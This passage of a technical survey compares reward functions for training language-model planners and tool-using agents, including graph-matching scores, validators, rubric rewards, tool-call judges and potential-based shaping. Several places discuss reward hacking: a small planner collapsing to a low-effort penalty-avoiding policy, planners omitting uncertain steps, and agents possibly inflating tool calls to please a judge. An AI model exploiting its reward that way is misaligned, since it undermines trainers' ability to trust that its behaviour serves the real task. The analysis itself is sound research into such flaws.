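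The fall in recall is more interesting. After GRPO the planner chose fewer tools. Those it chose were more often right, but it missed more of the tools it needed. Node recall on hard tasks fell at all three sizes. This is what one would expect if the planners had learned to leave out steps they were unsure about, and the arithmetic of the reward favours doing so. Suppose a planner considers adding one more arrow, which has probability p of being correct. Its expected F1 changes from 2c/(n + m) to 2(c + p)/(n + m + 1), which is an improvement only if

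p > c/(n + m)

The right-hand side is half the current F1. At the hard-task average of about 0.66, an arrow is worth drawing only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of being right. If a planner can't place a step with that much confidence, it does better to drop the step, because keeping it without an arrow incurs a −2 penalty.

The bonus favors guessing over omission. If the rest of the Lisbon plan is certain to be right, and the forecast must go to either B or I, then guessing W→I scores better on average than omitting W as long as the guess has at least a 9% chance of being correct. On a hard task, however, some other arrow is probably wrong, so the plan would not earn the bonus anyway. Omitting uncertain tools is therefore consistent with both the reward and the recall figures, but Wei and colleagues did not test whether the planner did this. They could have checked whether the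 missing tools were the ones whose arrows the planner predicted with the least confidence.

The smallest planner, with 0.6 billion parameters, has no GRPO results because its training was unstable. Wei and colleagues link this to reward hacking, in which a model with too little capacity converges to a low-effort policy that avoids penalties without solving the task. The large penalties may also have contributed, since a single reward of −10 in a group shrinks the differences between the valid plans' advantages.

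None of these figures measures whether a task succeeds. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, treats graph quality and task success separately because a plausible graph can execute poorly. Wei and colleagues ran an end-to-end test on StableToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, with GPT-4o executing the plans. Tasks succeeded 59.8% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter planner, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4 when it chose one call at a time and 70.3% when it could search over alternatives. But the team didn't run the supervised-only planner on this test or train any planner on an outcome reward alone, so the results don't show whether scoring the arrows led to more finished tasks.

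### Other ways to measure a match

Edge F1 looks only at arrows. Graph edit distance (GED) covers steps as well, by counting the smallest number of changes that turn one graph into the other. A change can add or delete a step, add or delete an arrow, or relabel a step. *OrchDAG* converts this distance into a reward between 0 and 1:

R_DAG = 1 − GED(plan, reference) / (GED(plan, ∅) + GED(reference, ∅))

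Here ∅ is the empty graph, so the denominator is the total edit distance for deleting both graphs. The total reward is a format reward plus R_DAG times an adjustable weight. Two steps match only if they use the same tool with the same inputs, so a flight search for the wrong dates would lower the reward.

With groups of eight rollouts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on this reward produced fully correct graphs for 23% of test requests after 15 training steps and 40.2% after 45. In the ablation, the reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, and accuracy was still 0 after 15 steps. The all-fail groups described earlier probably explain much of this, because the untrained model predicted about 2% of the graphs correctly, and at that rate 85% of groups of eight contain no match. The ablation is good evidence that partial credit speeds up learning, but both versions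 rewarded agreement with the reference rather than completion of the task.

Partial credit also had limits. A 3-billion-parameter model still scored 0 after 15 steps with groups of four. When the larger model was trained for longer, its performance dropped sharply around step 51, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence and too little exploration. Switching from GRPO to DAPO prevented the collapse.

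Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, apply edit distance to questions that require several searches. To name the first African American mayor of the most populous US city, for example, a model must first identify the city. GPT-4o wrote reference plans made of such subquestions and carried them out, and the team kept only plans that led to the right answer. This is a stricter test than Wei and colleagues' references had to pass. The structural reward is

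R_str = exp(−GED(plan, reference) / (N + E))

where N and E are the numbers of steps and arrows in the reference. Two further rewards use the part of the graph that the plan and the reference share. One compares the wording of the matched subquestions, and the other compares their answers. The full reward is

R = w × (0.1 × format + 0.5 × structure + 0.5 × wording + 0.5 × subquestion answers) + final answer

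w = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 45)/10))

where t is the training step. The weight w starts at 0.99, reaches 0.5 at step 45 and is below 0.01 by step 100. Training lasts 200 steps, so for the second half the model learns almost entirely from the final answer. Luo and colleagues want the model to learn to plan early on, without letting errors in the reference plans hold it back later.

They removed the components one at a time from a 3-billion-parameter model. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, the share of exactly correct answers was:

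| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All components | 27.3% |
| No structural reward | 26.0% |
| No change of weights during training | 25.3% |
| No reward for wording | 25.2% |
| No reward for subquestion answers | 23.2% |
| Jin and colleagues' outcome-only method, same data | 23.5% |

The full reward beat the outcome-only method by 3.8 points, and by 5.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. This is better evidence than Wei and colleagues offer, because it comes from measuring answers and includes an outcome-only comparison. But the graph score contributed only 1.3 points. Without the reward for subquestion answers, the model did no better than the outcome-only method, even though it was still rewarded for its plan's structure and wording. Most of the benefit seems to depend on checking intermediate results, which reflect how well the model carried out the plan more than the plan's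 form.

The extra rewards were also slow to compute. In a timing test with the 7-billion-parameter model, an update took 685 seconds with them and 369 with the outcome-only reward. Computing the rewards took 112 seconds instead of 1, and longer rollouts accounted for much of the remaining increase. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) notes that exact graph edit distance is generally intractable in practice. It can be computed for plans with a handful of steps, but large workflows may need an approximation.

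Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, avoid graphs altogether. Their planner writes an ordered list of steps, each with a tool. If the reference has m steps, the planner earns

r_i = 1/m if step i uses the same tool as step i of the reference, and 0 otherwise

and the total reward is the sum. On ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that need a chain of about four tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter planner trained this way reached 56.5% success. When the team replaced the planning reward with a reward for final success alone, the figure fell to 23.4%. That is well below the 46.2% of a model of the same size that only imitated examples. It is the largest gap in favour of a reference-based reward in these experiments, although it comes from one model on one benchmark. Wang, Lu and colleagues say that the reward discourages plans that are too long, because extra steps earn nothing. But extra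 steps cost nothing either, so a perfect plan followed by five useless calls still earns 1.

The choice of measure matters even for a plan as small as the Lisbon one. In the next table, every edit counts as 1, and the reference lists its steps in the order F, H, W, B, I.

| Plan | Wei and colleagues' function | *OrchDAG*'s graph score | Luo and colleagues' structural reward | Step-by-step match |
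|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same arrows, listed as H, F, B, W, I | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| W→B in place of W→I | 3.75 | 0.889 | 0.801 | 1 |
| W left out | 4.29 | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.4 |
| W included with no arrow | −2 | 0.941 | 0.895 | 1 |

Wei and colleagues' function and *OrchDAG*'s score rank the last three plans in opposite orders. The plan with a forecast that no other step uses ranks worst under Wei and colleagues' function and best under *OrchDAG*'s score. The step-by-step match can't detect the missing arrow, but it takes away 80% of the reward for a harmless change of order. So two teams using the same reference plan could train their planners to behave differently.

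### Tasks with several good plans

The central objection to all these measures is that many tasks have more than one good plan. DeepSeek-V3's results on Wei and colleagues' benchmark suggest that this is a serious problem. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference plans, but when the team tested it as a planner, it matched them exactly on only 51.1% of the easy tasks and 8.2% of the hard ones. Either many of its plans are poor or many requests have several reasonable plans, and either would be a problem for a reward that treats one stored plan as correct. The 0.6-billion-parameter planner, after supervised training alone, matched 16.0% of the hard references, while GPT-4o matched 9.8%. Such a small model is unlikely to plan better than GPT-4o, and it had probably learned patterns in DeepSeek-V3's plans from the 3,000 examples.

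A good plan that differs from the reference can miss the bonus, and GRPO can also train the model against it. Suppose a group contains two copies of the Lisbon reference plan, one plan that omits the weather, and one workable alternative that uses W→B. Wei and colleagues' rewards are 10, 10, 4.29 and 3.75, which give advantages of about +1.00, +1.00, −0.91 and −1.09. Training therefore discourages the workable alternative more strongly than the plan that omits the weather, even if the alternative led to the best weekend of the four.

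Luo and colleagues reply that a similarity score gives partial credit to different plans rather than demanding strict imitation. That is true, but their structural reward gives the alternative plan 0.801, the same as the plan with no weather step. Their reward for the final answer protects unusual plans better, because a model that uses one and answers correctly still earns a full point, and by the end of training that point is nearly all of the available reward.

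To check whether their trained model still produced varied plans, Luo and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 125 questions. The 254 correct answers contained 144 distinct plans after duplicates for the same question were merged, which they take as evidence that the model is not tied to a single plan. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every question with at least one correct answer automatically contributes one plan. If all 125 questions had a correct answer, only 19 of the 144 plans would be true alternatives. If only 51 did, the fewest possible, 93 would be. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training still aims at a single reference, and they leave training on several valid plans to future work.

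In classical planning, where a program can check whether a plan reaches the goal, there is a neater solution. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, use the reward

R = 1 if the plan is valid, and otherwise L / (length of the reference)

where L is the length of the longest unbroken run of actions that the plan shares with the reference. If the reference is A, B, C, D, E, F, G and an invalid plan reads A, B, B, C, E, F, G, the longest shared run is E, F, G and the reward is 3/7. Any valid plan earns 1, however little it resembles the reference, so the comparison affects only plans that fail.

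Huang and colleagues first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate plans of 3 to 16 actions, then tested it on problems that needed 17 to 32. Reinforcement learning on a tenth of these longer problems raised the share of valid plans on the rest from 34.8% to 41.5%. Supervised training on the same tenth raised it to only 37.7%. The team didn't train a version that rewarded validity alone, so we don't know how much the shared run contributed.

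Some bias towards the single reference remains even here. An invalid plan that resembles the reference still scores higher than one that nearly succeeds in a different way, and a plan that copies the whole reference and then adds an illegal action scores 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest measuring the distance to several plans, which a conventional planning program could supply. That would be harder for the Lisbon weekend, which has no such program to list good plans and no validator to check them.

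Where no validator exists, the trainer can loosen the comparison. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (2024) considers every order of steps that the reference graph permits. The Lisbon plan has eight such orders, and the step-by-step match gives full reward to only one of them. Considering all eight removes the penalty for harmless reordering, but not the one for using W→B. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards a model for covering the reference steps in dependency order and allows some extra calls before penalizing them, because a complex task can require exploration.

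Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, come closest to testing whether a looser match works better. They trained small models to solve mathematics problems with tools, using a 235-billion-parameter model's solutions as references. One version rewarded only the final answer, and another also rewarded a strict match with the reference's sequence of calls. The third required the same set of tools in any order, and added a reward if every call ran without an error. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

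| Model | Final answer only | Strict sequence | Same tools in any order, plus valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.69% | 6.95% | 9.89% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 38.62% | 38.94% | 40.90% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 26.13% | 26.64% | 28.63% |

Strict matching added at most half a point to the outcome reward, while the looser version added between 2.3 and 3.2 points. Strict matching also led to a steady rise in invalid tool calls during training. This fits the objection well, but the looser version included the extra reward for valid calls, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the freedom of order. Matching sets of tools is a much weaker test than matching arrows. A Lisbon plan with every dependency wrong would pass if it used the right five tools.

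Another option is to make the reference only part of the evidence. *EnvFactory* (2026) starts from the observation that valid sequences of calls are often not unique, and that neither a reference sequence nor the final state of a database is enough to judge them. It combines the two:

R = α × (match with the reference calls) + (1 − α) × (match with the final state) − γ × (length penalty)

A plan that takes an unusual route to the right final state keeps the second part of the reward but loses some of the first. How much it loses depends on α, so the trainer has to decide how far to trust the reference. *GraphThink* (2026), a method for planning robot tasks, computes its structural reward by checking each step against a graph of the transitions the domain allows, so it doesn't need a single reference sequence.

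## The case for scoring structure without a reference plan

Researchers who hold the third view think a trainer can reward good structure without storing a correct plan. A program can check that the budget step has prices to add up, whichever search came first. The plan that sends the forecast to the budget step would pass this check, as would the reference plan. But the trainer has to decide in advance what makes a plan good, and the available rules differ greatly in how much they guarantee. Passing some rules proves that a plan works, while other rules reward a plan for containing many searches.

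### Exact validators

The strictest checks come from automated planning. VAL, a program that Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004, takes as input the rules of a domain, a starting state, a goal and a plan. It runs the same precondition and goal tests as the three-test reward described earlier, updating the state after each action.

Suppose blocks a, b and c lie on a table, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. If a plan picks up b, stacks it on c and then stacks a on b, VAL stops at the third action because the hand is not holding a. It can also print repair advice, which here is to make "holding a" true.

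Verma and colleagues used this output in PDDL-Instruct, a training method named after the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for such rules. The model first studies correct and incorrect plans with explanations. It then writes its own plans, listing the facts that hold after each action, and VAL checks them. The team ran up to 15 rounds of this, giving the model either a bare verdict on each action or VAL's detailed account of the error. The share of valid plans from Llama-3-8B was:

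| Training | Blocksworld | Blocksworld with disguised names | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Explained examples only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Both stages, bare verdicts | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both stages, detailed feedback | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Each figure comes from 100 tasks, so the 5-point gap between the two kinds of feedback in Blocksworld could be due to chance. The 15-point gap with disguised names is less likely to be.

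These results don't show that detailed feedback would make a better reward, because PDDL-Instruct uses loss functions instead of reinforcement learning. For each step, the loss counts the facts the model got wrong about the next state and adds 0.1 times a penalty, which is 1 for a failed precondition and 1.5 for a missed goal. Once the model has written a plan, its penalty is a fixed number, which has no gradient. A policy-gradient method would link the penalty to the plan's probability, but the published algorithm does not include one. The model may have learned mainly from prompts that contained VAL's feedback.

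Trainers can also use a validator's output directly as the reward, but this slows training. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), an epoch of reinforcement learning with the validator VAL took about five times as long as supervised training, because the system had to sample, decode and validate many plans.

The larger obstacle is writing the rules. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) has the model write them by translating a request in ordinary language into a PDDL domain and goal. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, then has 60 seconds to find a plan. It returns 1 or 0, with diagnostics such as syntax errors and unreachable goals. This could extend exact checking to the Lisbon weekend, but the guarantee would cover only the problem the model wrote. If the model left the 800-euro limit out of the goal, the planner could find a 950-euro trip and return 1.

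### Legal transitions

*GraphThink* uses a weaker check that needs less detailed rules. Its planner writes subtasks for a simulated household robot in ALFRED, a benchmark with instructions such as putting a clean tomato slice in a bowl. The 12 types of subtask include picking up, slicing and heating. A language model compares what each subtask requires with the results of the others. It then draws an arrow from one subtask to another if the second can directly follow the first, whether or not the second depends on the first.

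The reward is a sum of four parts, each worth up to 1:

R = format + objects + transitions + instruction

The object score measures how many of the plan's objects exist in the room, averaged over the kinds of object the plan uses. The transition score is 1 if every pair of neighbouring subtasks is permitted and 0 otherwise. Neither score depends on the request, so a robot asked to heat a potato could get full marks on both with a plan to put an apple on a shelf.

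The instruction score is meant to prevent this, but it reintroduces a reference plan. A plan gets 0.5 if it includes all the critical subtasks of the stored plan, and 1 only if it matches the stored plan exactly. A good plan that differs from the stored one can therefore get 3.5 out of 4, a much smaller loss than under Wei and colleagues' function, which gave the workable W→B plan 3.75 out of 10.

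The team removed parts of the reward from a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on ordinary tasks in unfamiliar rooms and on a new set of 1,396 longer tasks:

| Reward | Ordinary tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| No object score | 91.7% | 76.5% |
| No transition score | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| Neither object nor transition score | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| No instruction score | 84.7% | 55.6% |

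The row without an instruction score supports this view. That model never used a stored plan in reinforcement learning, yet it planned 84.7% of ordinary tasks correctly. The base model, without any reinforcement learning, planned 52.6% correctly, even with a checker that sent its illegal plans back for correction.

However, *GraphThink* counts any plan that breaks the task graph as a failure. The test therefore applies the same rule as the transition reward, and some of the 42-point gain on long tasks comes from learning that rule. A language model evaluates plans that obey the graph but differ from the stored plan. Running the plans in the simulator is a more independent test. The whole system completed 68.5% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms there, but the team did not run the versions with missing rewards.

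### Internal consistency

For many tasks, nobody can list even the permitted transitions. A program can still check that a plan does not contradict itself. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalPlan*, do this for programming lessons in which several agents teach a learner. The plan assigns each step to an agent and gives each agent a set of tools. Its structural reward is

R = (acyclicity + dependency completeness + agent-tool relevance) / 3

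Acyclicity is 1 if the graph has no cycle and 0 otherwise. Dependency completeness is the share of arrows that start from an existing step. Agent-tool relevance is the average of two shares. The first is the share of steps whose agent has the tool the step uses, and the second is the share of tools implied by the plan's wording that at least one agent has.

A separate gate subtracts 10 from plans that are unreadable, contain a cycle or give an agent a tool it lacks. Every plan that passes the gate therefore already has full marks for acyclicity and for half of agent-tool relevance. Its structural reward simplifies to

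R = 1/2 + (dependency completeness)/3 + (share of implied tools available)/6

GRPO compares plans within a group, so the constant half has no effect on training. The other half is a weak check, because Wen and colleagues set dependency completeness to 1 when a plan has no arrows. If the Lisbon planner deleted all four arrows and gave its agents the right tools, it would earn the full structural reward, even though the budget step could start before any prices arrived.

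Two more rewards use word matching to apply criteria specific to teaching. One measures how many terms from the learner's profile appear in the plan, and the other checks for four teaching phases, such as demonstrating an idea and having the learner apply it. None of the rewards requires a reference plan, although the model had first learned to imitate plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter planner's score for suitable tool assignments from 0.55 to 0.69. To see whether the plans worked, the team had GPT-4o agents teach a simulated learner and then checked the learner's final code. The 8-billion-parameter planner's graphs were the most similar to the reference graphs of the nine systems tested, at 0.82, but it had the lowest solve rate, 77%. GPT-5.4 had the least similar graphs, at 0.43, and a solve rate of 90%. The 32-billion-parameter planner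 did well on both, at 0.81 and 92%. These results are a reason not to judge planners by how closely their graphs match a reference. The team tested the effect of each training stage only on unexecuted plans, so the results don't show whether the structural reward helped learners.

Wen and colleagues also found that a gate can be too strict. They first penalised plans that had no learner participation or no step that ran code. Whole groups of rollouts failed the same check, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from, so the team moved both requirements into the graded rewards.

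### Rubrics and measures of breadth

Consistency is a low bar for a research report, where most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to look up. Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, reward a plan for covering the right topics and for having a shape that they expect to be useful. Their planner, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, draws a graph with three kinds of node. Search nodes send queries to the web, aggregate nodes combine the results into short branch reports, and a single answer node writes the final report. The planner sees the first search results and can revise the graph once. Only the revised graph earns reward:

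R = valid × (0.40 × rubric coverage + 0.30 × search quality + 0.30 × graph expressiveness)

The validity gate, "Valid", is 1 if the graph parses, is connected, has no cycle, uses only permitted node types and has exactly one answer node, and 0 otherwise.

**Rubric coverage** compares the plan with a list of points that a good answer should cover. A stronger language model writes this list in advance for each question, using web results. If someone asks whether Lisbon is a good choice for a weekend in November, one point might be the chance of rain. A small model converts that point and each part of the plan into vectors, and the point's score is its similarity to the closest part. The coverage score is the weighted average of these scores. Many different plans can score well, but the trainer still needs reference content for every question. A plan also gets credit for mentioning a topic even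 if its search would find nothing, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that similarity can over-credit incomplete content.

**Search quality** gives equal weight to rubric coverage and distinctness. Rubric coverage is computed as before, but using only the search queries. Distinctness is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of queries.

**Graph expressiveness** is about shape:

graph expressiveness = 0.4 × synthesis breadth + 0.4 × integration + 0.2 × search breadth

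Synthesis breadth rises with the number and diversity of branch reports that feed the answer. Integration is the average of two shares: searches that feed at least two branches, and branches that draw on at least two inputs. Search breadth depends only on the number of searches, k:

search breadth = 1 − 1/k

The search breadth score is 0.75 with four searches and 0.875 with eight, whether or not the extra four help. Search breadth makes up 0.2 of a term with weight 0.3, so the extra searches directly raise the total reward by only 0.06 × 0.125 = 0.0075.

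The effect on distinctness can be larger. Suppose the four original Lisbon queries have an average similarity of 0.5, and every new query feeds two branches, so integration does not fall. If the planner copies each query once, distinctness falls from 0.5 to 0.43. This lowers the reward by about 0.011, more than the gain from search breadth. But if the planner adds four queries that are unrelated to Lisbon and to each other, distinctness rises to 0.89 and the reward rises by about 0.059. Rubric coverage cannot fall, because it uses only the closest match for each point. The reward therefore discourages repetition but favours irrelevant variety. During training the graphs grew, and the number of arrows increased faster than the number of nodes. Hussain and colleagues interpret this as greater reuse of evidence, but the reward would favour this pattern even if the added links were useless.

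The experiments suggest that the plans did become more useful. After the planner's training, the team fixed it and trained a separate answerer to write the branch reports and the final report. They compared this staged training with joint training, in which both parts learned at once from a reward for the final answer. All versions began with the same supervised training. The benchmark scores, where higher is better, were:

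| Training | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 36.3 | 39.1 | 63.8 |
| Joint, final-answer reward | 37.1 | 38.3 | 66.9 |
| Staged, full rewards | 41.8 | 42.0 | 71.4 |
| Staged, no rubric coverage | 36.3 | 37.9 | 65.2 |
| Staged, no search quality | 38.9 | 39.7 | 68.8 |
| Staged, no graph expressiveness | 34.1 | 35.8 | 66.3 |

The joint baseline differs from the staged system in both schedule and reward, and the staged answerer also receives extra rewards for its branch reports. The gap between 41.8 and 37.1 on DeepResearchBench therefore doesn't show that structural rewards beat outcome rewards. The team could have separated these effects by training the planner first and rewarding it for the quality of the answers a fixed answerer produced from its plans. That version would have kept the staged schedule without rewarding the plan's form.

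In a second test, the team gave plans from different planners to the same answerer, GPT-4.1. On DeepResearchBench, answers based on the staged planner's plans scored 39.8, compared with 37.5 for the jointly trained planner and 35.4 for the supervised one. Answers based on plans from GPT-5, which was prompted to plan without further training, scored 39.5. This is the best evidence here that a reward without a reference plan can improve the final result, because the scores measure answers and only the plans differ. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the gains from staged training come from the planner. That seems too strong for DeepResearchBench, where the staged planner's lead over the joint one was 2.3 points with a fixed answerer and 4.7 in the full system.

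The team ran ablations that removed one planner reward at a time. With all three rewards, the model averaged 51.7 over the three benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for the model that had only supervised training. The average fell to 45.4 without graph expressiveness and to 46.5 without rubric coverage, so training with two of the three rewards could be no better than skipping reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that each reward limits the damage from the others. For instance, the planner's graphs became simpler and less integrated when it was trained without the expressiveness reward. The scores are averages over several random seeds, but the team doesn't report how much they varied between seeds.

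Feedback from the web mattered about as much as the structural terms. A version that could not revise its plan after seeing search results scored 35.1 on DeepResearchBench, 6.7 points below the full system.

In early experiments, a strict format check also made the answerer's training unstable, because one malformed node reduced the reward for the whole answer to zero. Suppose five answers in a group of six score 0.7 and the sixth scores 0 because of an error near the end. The sixth gets an advantage of −2.24, and GRPO applies this to every token, including the branch reports the model completed correctly. The team switched to giving partial credit for finished branches. This wouldn't change the advantage in the example, since the lowest of six otherwise equal answers always gets −2.24. Partial credit helps when the other scores vary, because an answer with one late error can then rank above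 a complete but poor one. The team kept the zero reward for malformed plans; plans are shorter than answers, and the model had already learned to format them.

### Judging whether the tool calls are complete

DecomposeR's planner reward scores plans only by comparing text or measuring the graph's shape. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, instead use a language model to judge whether an agent made all the tool calls a question needed. They worked at WeChat, where few user questions come with verified answers. They argue that rewarding the final answer makes credit assignment harder, because it penalises good searches when the agent summarises the results badly.

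Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Tool-use Rewards (RLTR), therefore trains only the part of the agent that calls tools. An untrained model writes the answer. The judge reads the calls and returns 1 for complete or 0 for incomplete, and the reward averages several of its verdicts:

R = −1 if the format is invalid, and otherwise (average verdict) − (penalties for repeated and incorrect calls)

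Judging an agent's tool calls might work better than judging its final answer. Suppose a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai, and the agent looks up Beijing, invents the figures for Shanghai and produces a plausible answer. A judge of the final answer accepts it, even though the calls show that the agent never searched for Shanghai.

The team compared both kinds of judge with human labels on 925 attempts. Even the more accurate one, the judge of tool calls, agreed with people only 74.6% of the time, and the judge of answers agreed 65.3% of the time. Training used a smaller judge, which this test did not cover.

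The agents had a search tool and a code tool. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results on hard in-house questions and on 855 public questions with known answers were:

| Training | Complete tool calls, hard questions | Correct answers, public questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, whole agent | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Supervised, tool calls only | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Answer reward, whole agent (PPO) | 44.4% | 45.2% |
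| RLTR with GRPO | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| RLTR with PPO | 54.5% | 51.6% |

Li and colleagues report that RLTR improved planning by 8–12% over training the whole agent. This is weak evidence by itself because the planning metric measures what RLTR rewards, although a larger model does the judging. The public questions are a better test, and on them RLTR with PPO beat the answer reward by 6.4 points. Supervised training on tool calls alone had already put RLTR 3 points ahead before reinforcement learning, which then added 7.2 points for RLTR and 3.8 for the answer reward.

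The comparison also provides little evidence about rewards based on verified outcomes. The answer reward came from a language model that judged correctness without a stored answer, a kind of reward that Li and colleagues consider unreliable. RLTR outperformed this noisy outcome reward but might not outperform the exact-match reward that Jin and colleagues used. The experiments cover only Chinese-language questions and models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

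DeepSeek's objection that a policy learns to exploit a learned scorer also applies more to RLTR than to a cycle check. Under PPO, the number of tool calls grew during training. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of more complete research, but an agent could also make extra calls because they raise the judge's score. With GRPO, both the number of calls and the share of correct answers grew much less.

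## The case for rewarding progress along the dependency graph

Researchers who hold the fourth view would reward the agent for the steps it completes during execution, not for a plan it has yet to carry out. They would use the dependency graph differently, to determine how much finished work is still valid after a mistake. If the Lisbon agent searches for flights on the wrong weekend, the budget will be wrong too, but the weather forecast will be unaffected.

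An agent rewarded for progress may learn to repeat the same progress without finishing. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near the start, because it earned reward on half of each circle and lost none on the other half.

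### Potential-based shaping

The paper that Klassen's slides present contains the standard solution. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and add a reward for each change in the score:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a takes the agent from s to s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If Φ measures closeness to the goal and there is no discount (γ = 1), the bicycle loses exactly as much reward on one half of the circle as it gains on the other.

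By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen's version of the proof subtracts Φ(s) from the optimal value of each action in the original task. The resulting values satisfy the equation that defines the optimal values in the task with the extra reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

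This guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that it survives changes to the potential during training. A trainer who misjudges progress may slow the agent down but does not change which policy is optimal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that any extra reward of a different form can make a worse policy optimal, unless the trainer knows more about the task. For example, a one-time bonus for each milestone stops the agent from collecting the same reward twice, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which attempts score best.

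The guarantee has a condition that matters for agents. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting score is the same whatever the agent does, but the final score depends on its actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two places to stop. The first is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without a discount, the agent gets 1,000 for reaching the first and 110 for reaching the second, so it learns to prefer the worthless one.

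Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit. If the Lisbon agent finishes four of its five steps, each worth 0.2, and then gives up, the last transition subtracts the full 0.8 it has collected.

Potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO's advantages if the potential is zero at the end of every rollout. The extra rewards then change the total of every rollout of a task by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and GRPO only compares totals within a group. A group in which every rollout fails therefore still gives the policy no learning signal. The proof that shaping is harmless relies on this constant shift, so shaping doesn't help any trainer that only compares totals.

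One option is to give up the guarantee. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long computer tasks, keeps the final potential and adds a quarter of it to the outcome reward. A rollout that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so a failure never earns more than a success. But a policy that always fails can still have a higher average reward than one that sometimes passes. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing has an expected reward of 0.125, while one that never passes but always gets 90% of the way has an expected reward of 0.225, so training would favour the policy that never passes.

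The other way is to use a learner that uses each step's reward, not only the total. The theorem is less reassuring here than it seems. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. This is reassuring for methods such as Q-learning, which keep such estimates and correct them over time. GRPO keeps none, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) notes that a version of it that normalises rewards step by step never computes the sum in which the shaping rewards cancel.

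### Progress that depends on earlier progress

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a potential from a dependency graph. Its method, DARS, describes a task as a set of conditions c₁, …, c_M, with an arrow from one condition to another when the second presupposes the first. After each rollout, a language model called the annotator reads the whole transcript and marks where each step verifies a condition, breaks one, or repairs an earlier break. A repair removes the error, but the condition earns credit again only once the same step or a later one verifies it.

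A verified condition normally has a weight of 1. If something it depends on is broken, its weight is

w = e^(−λd)

where d is the number of arrows between the condition and its nearest broken prerequisite, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls. The further a piece of work lies downstream of a mistake, the less credit it keeps. Conditions on other branches keep full weight. The potential is the sum of the weights of all verified conditions divided by M, and the reward for a step is the change in the potential, limited to the range from −κ to κ.

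In the Lisbon rollout, the agent left the second traveller's fare out of the budget. The flight, hotel and weather searches each verify one of five conditions and earn 0.2, while the budget step earns 0. If the agent then writes an otherwise good itinerary, the itinerary step earns e⁻¹/5 ≈ 0.07 with λ = 1, because it depends on the incorrect budget. Plain GRPO gave all five steps the same advantage of −0.58.

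Chen and colleagues mostly combine these rewards with GiGPO. GiGPO then uses the DARS rewards to compare steps taken from the same state, but still uses the outcome to compare whole rollouts. The three searches are therefore still penalized when the rollout fails, but the step comparison can now offset that penalty.

The next example is a graph with four conditions, in which c₃ needs both c₁ and c₂, and c₄ needs c₃ (c₁→c₃←c₂ and c₃→c₄). All four are verified when the agent makes a mistake that breaks c₁. It then repairs c₁ in one step and verifies it in another. With λ = 1 and κ = 0.3, the rewards are:

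| Event | Weight earned by c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ | Potential | Change | Clipped change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verified | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | | |
| c₁ breaks | 0, 1, 0.368, 0.135 | 0.376 | −0.624 | −0.3 |
| c₁ is repaired | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | +0.374 | +0.3 |
| c₁ is verified again | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Sum | | | 0 | +0.25 |

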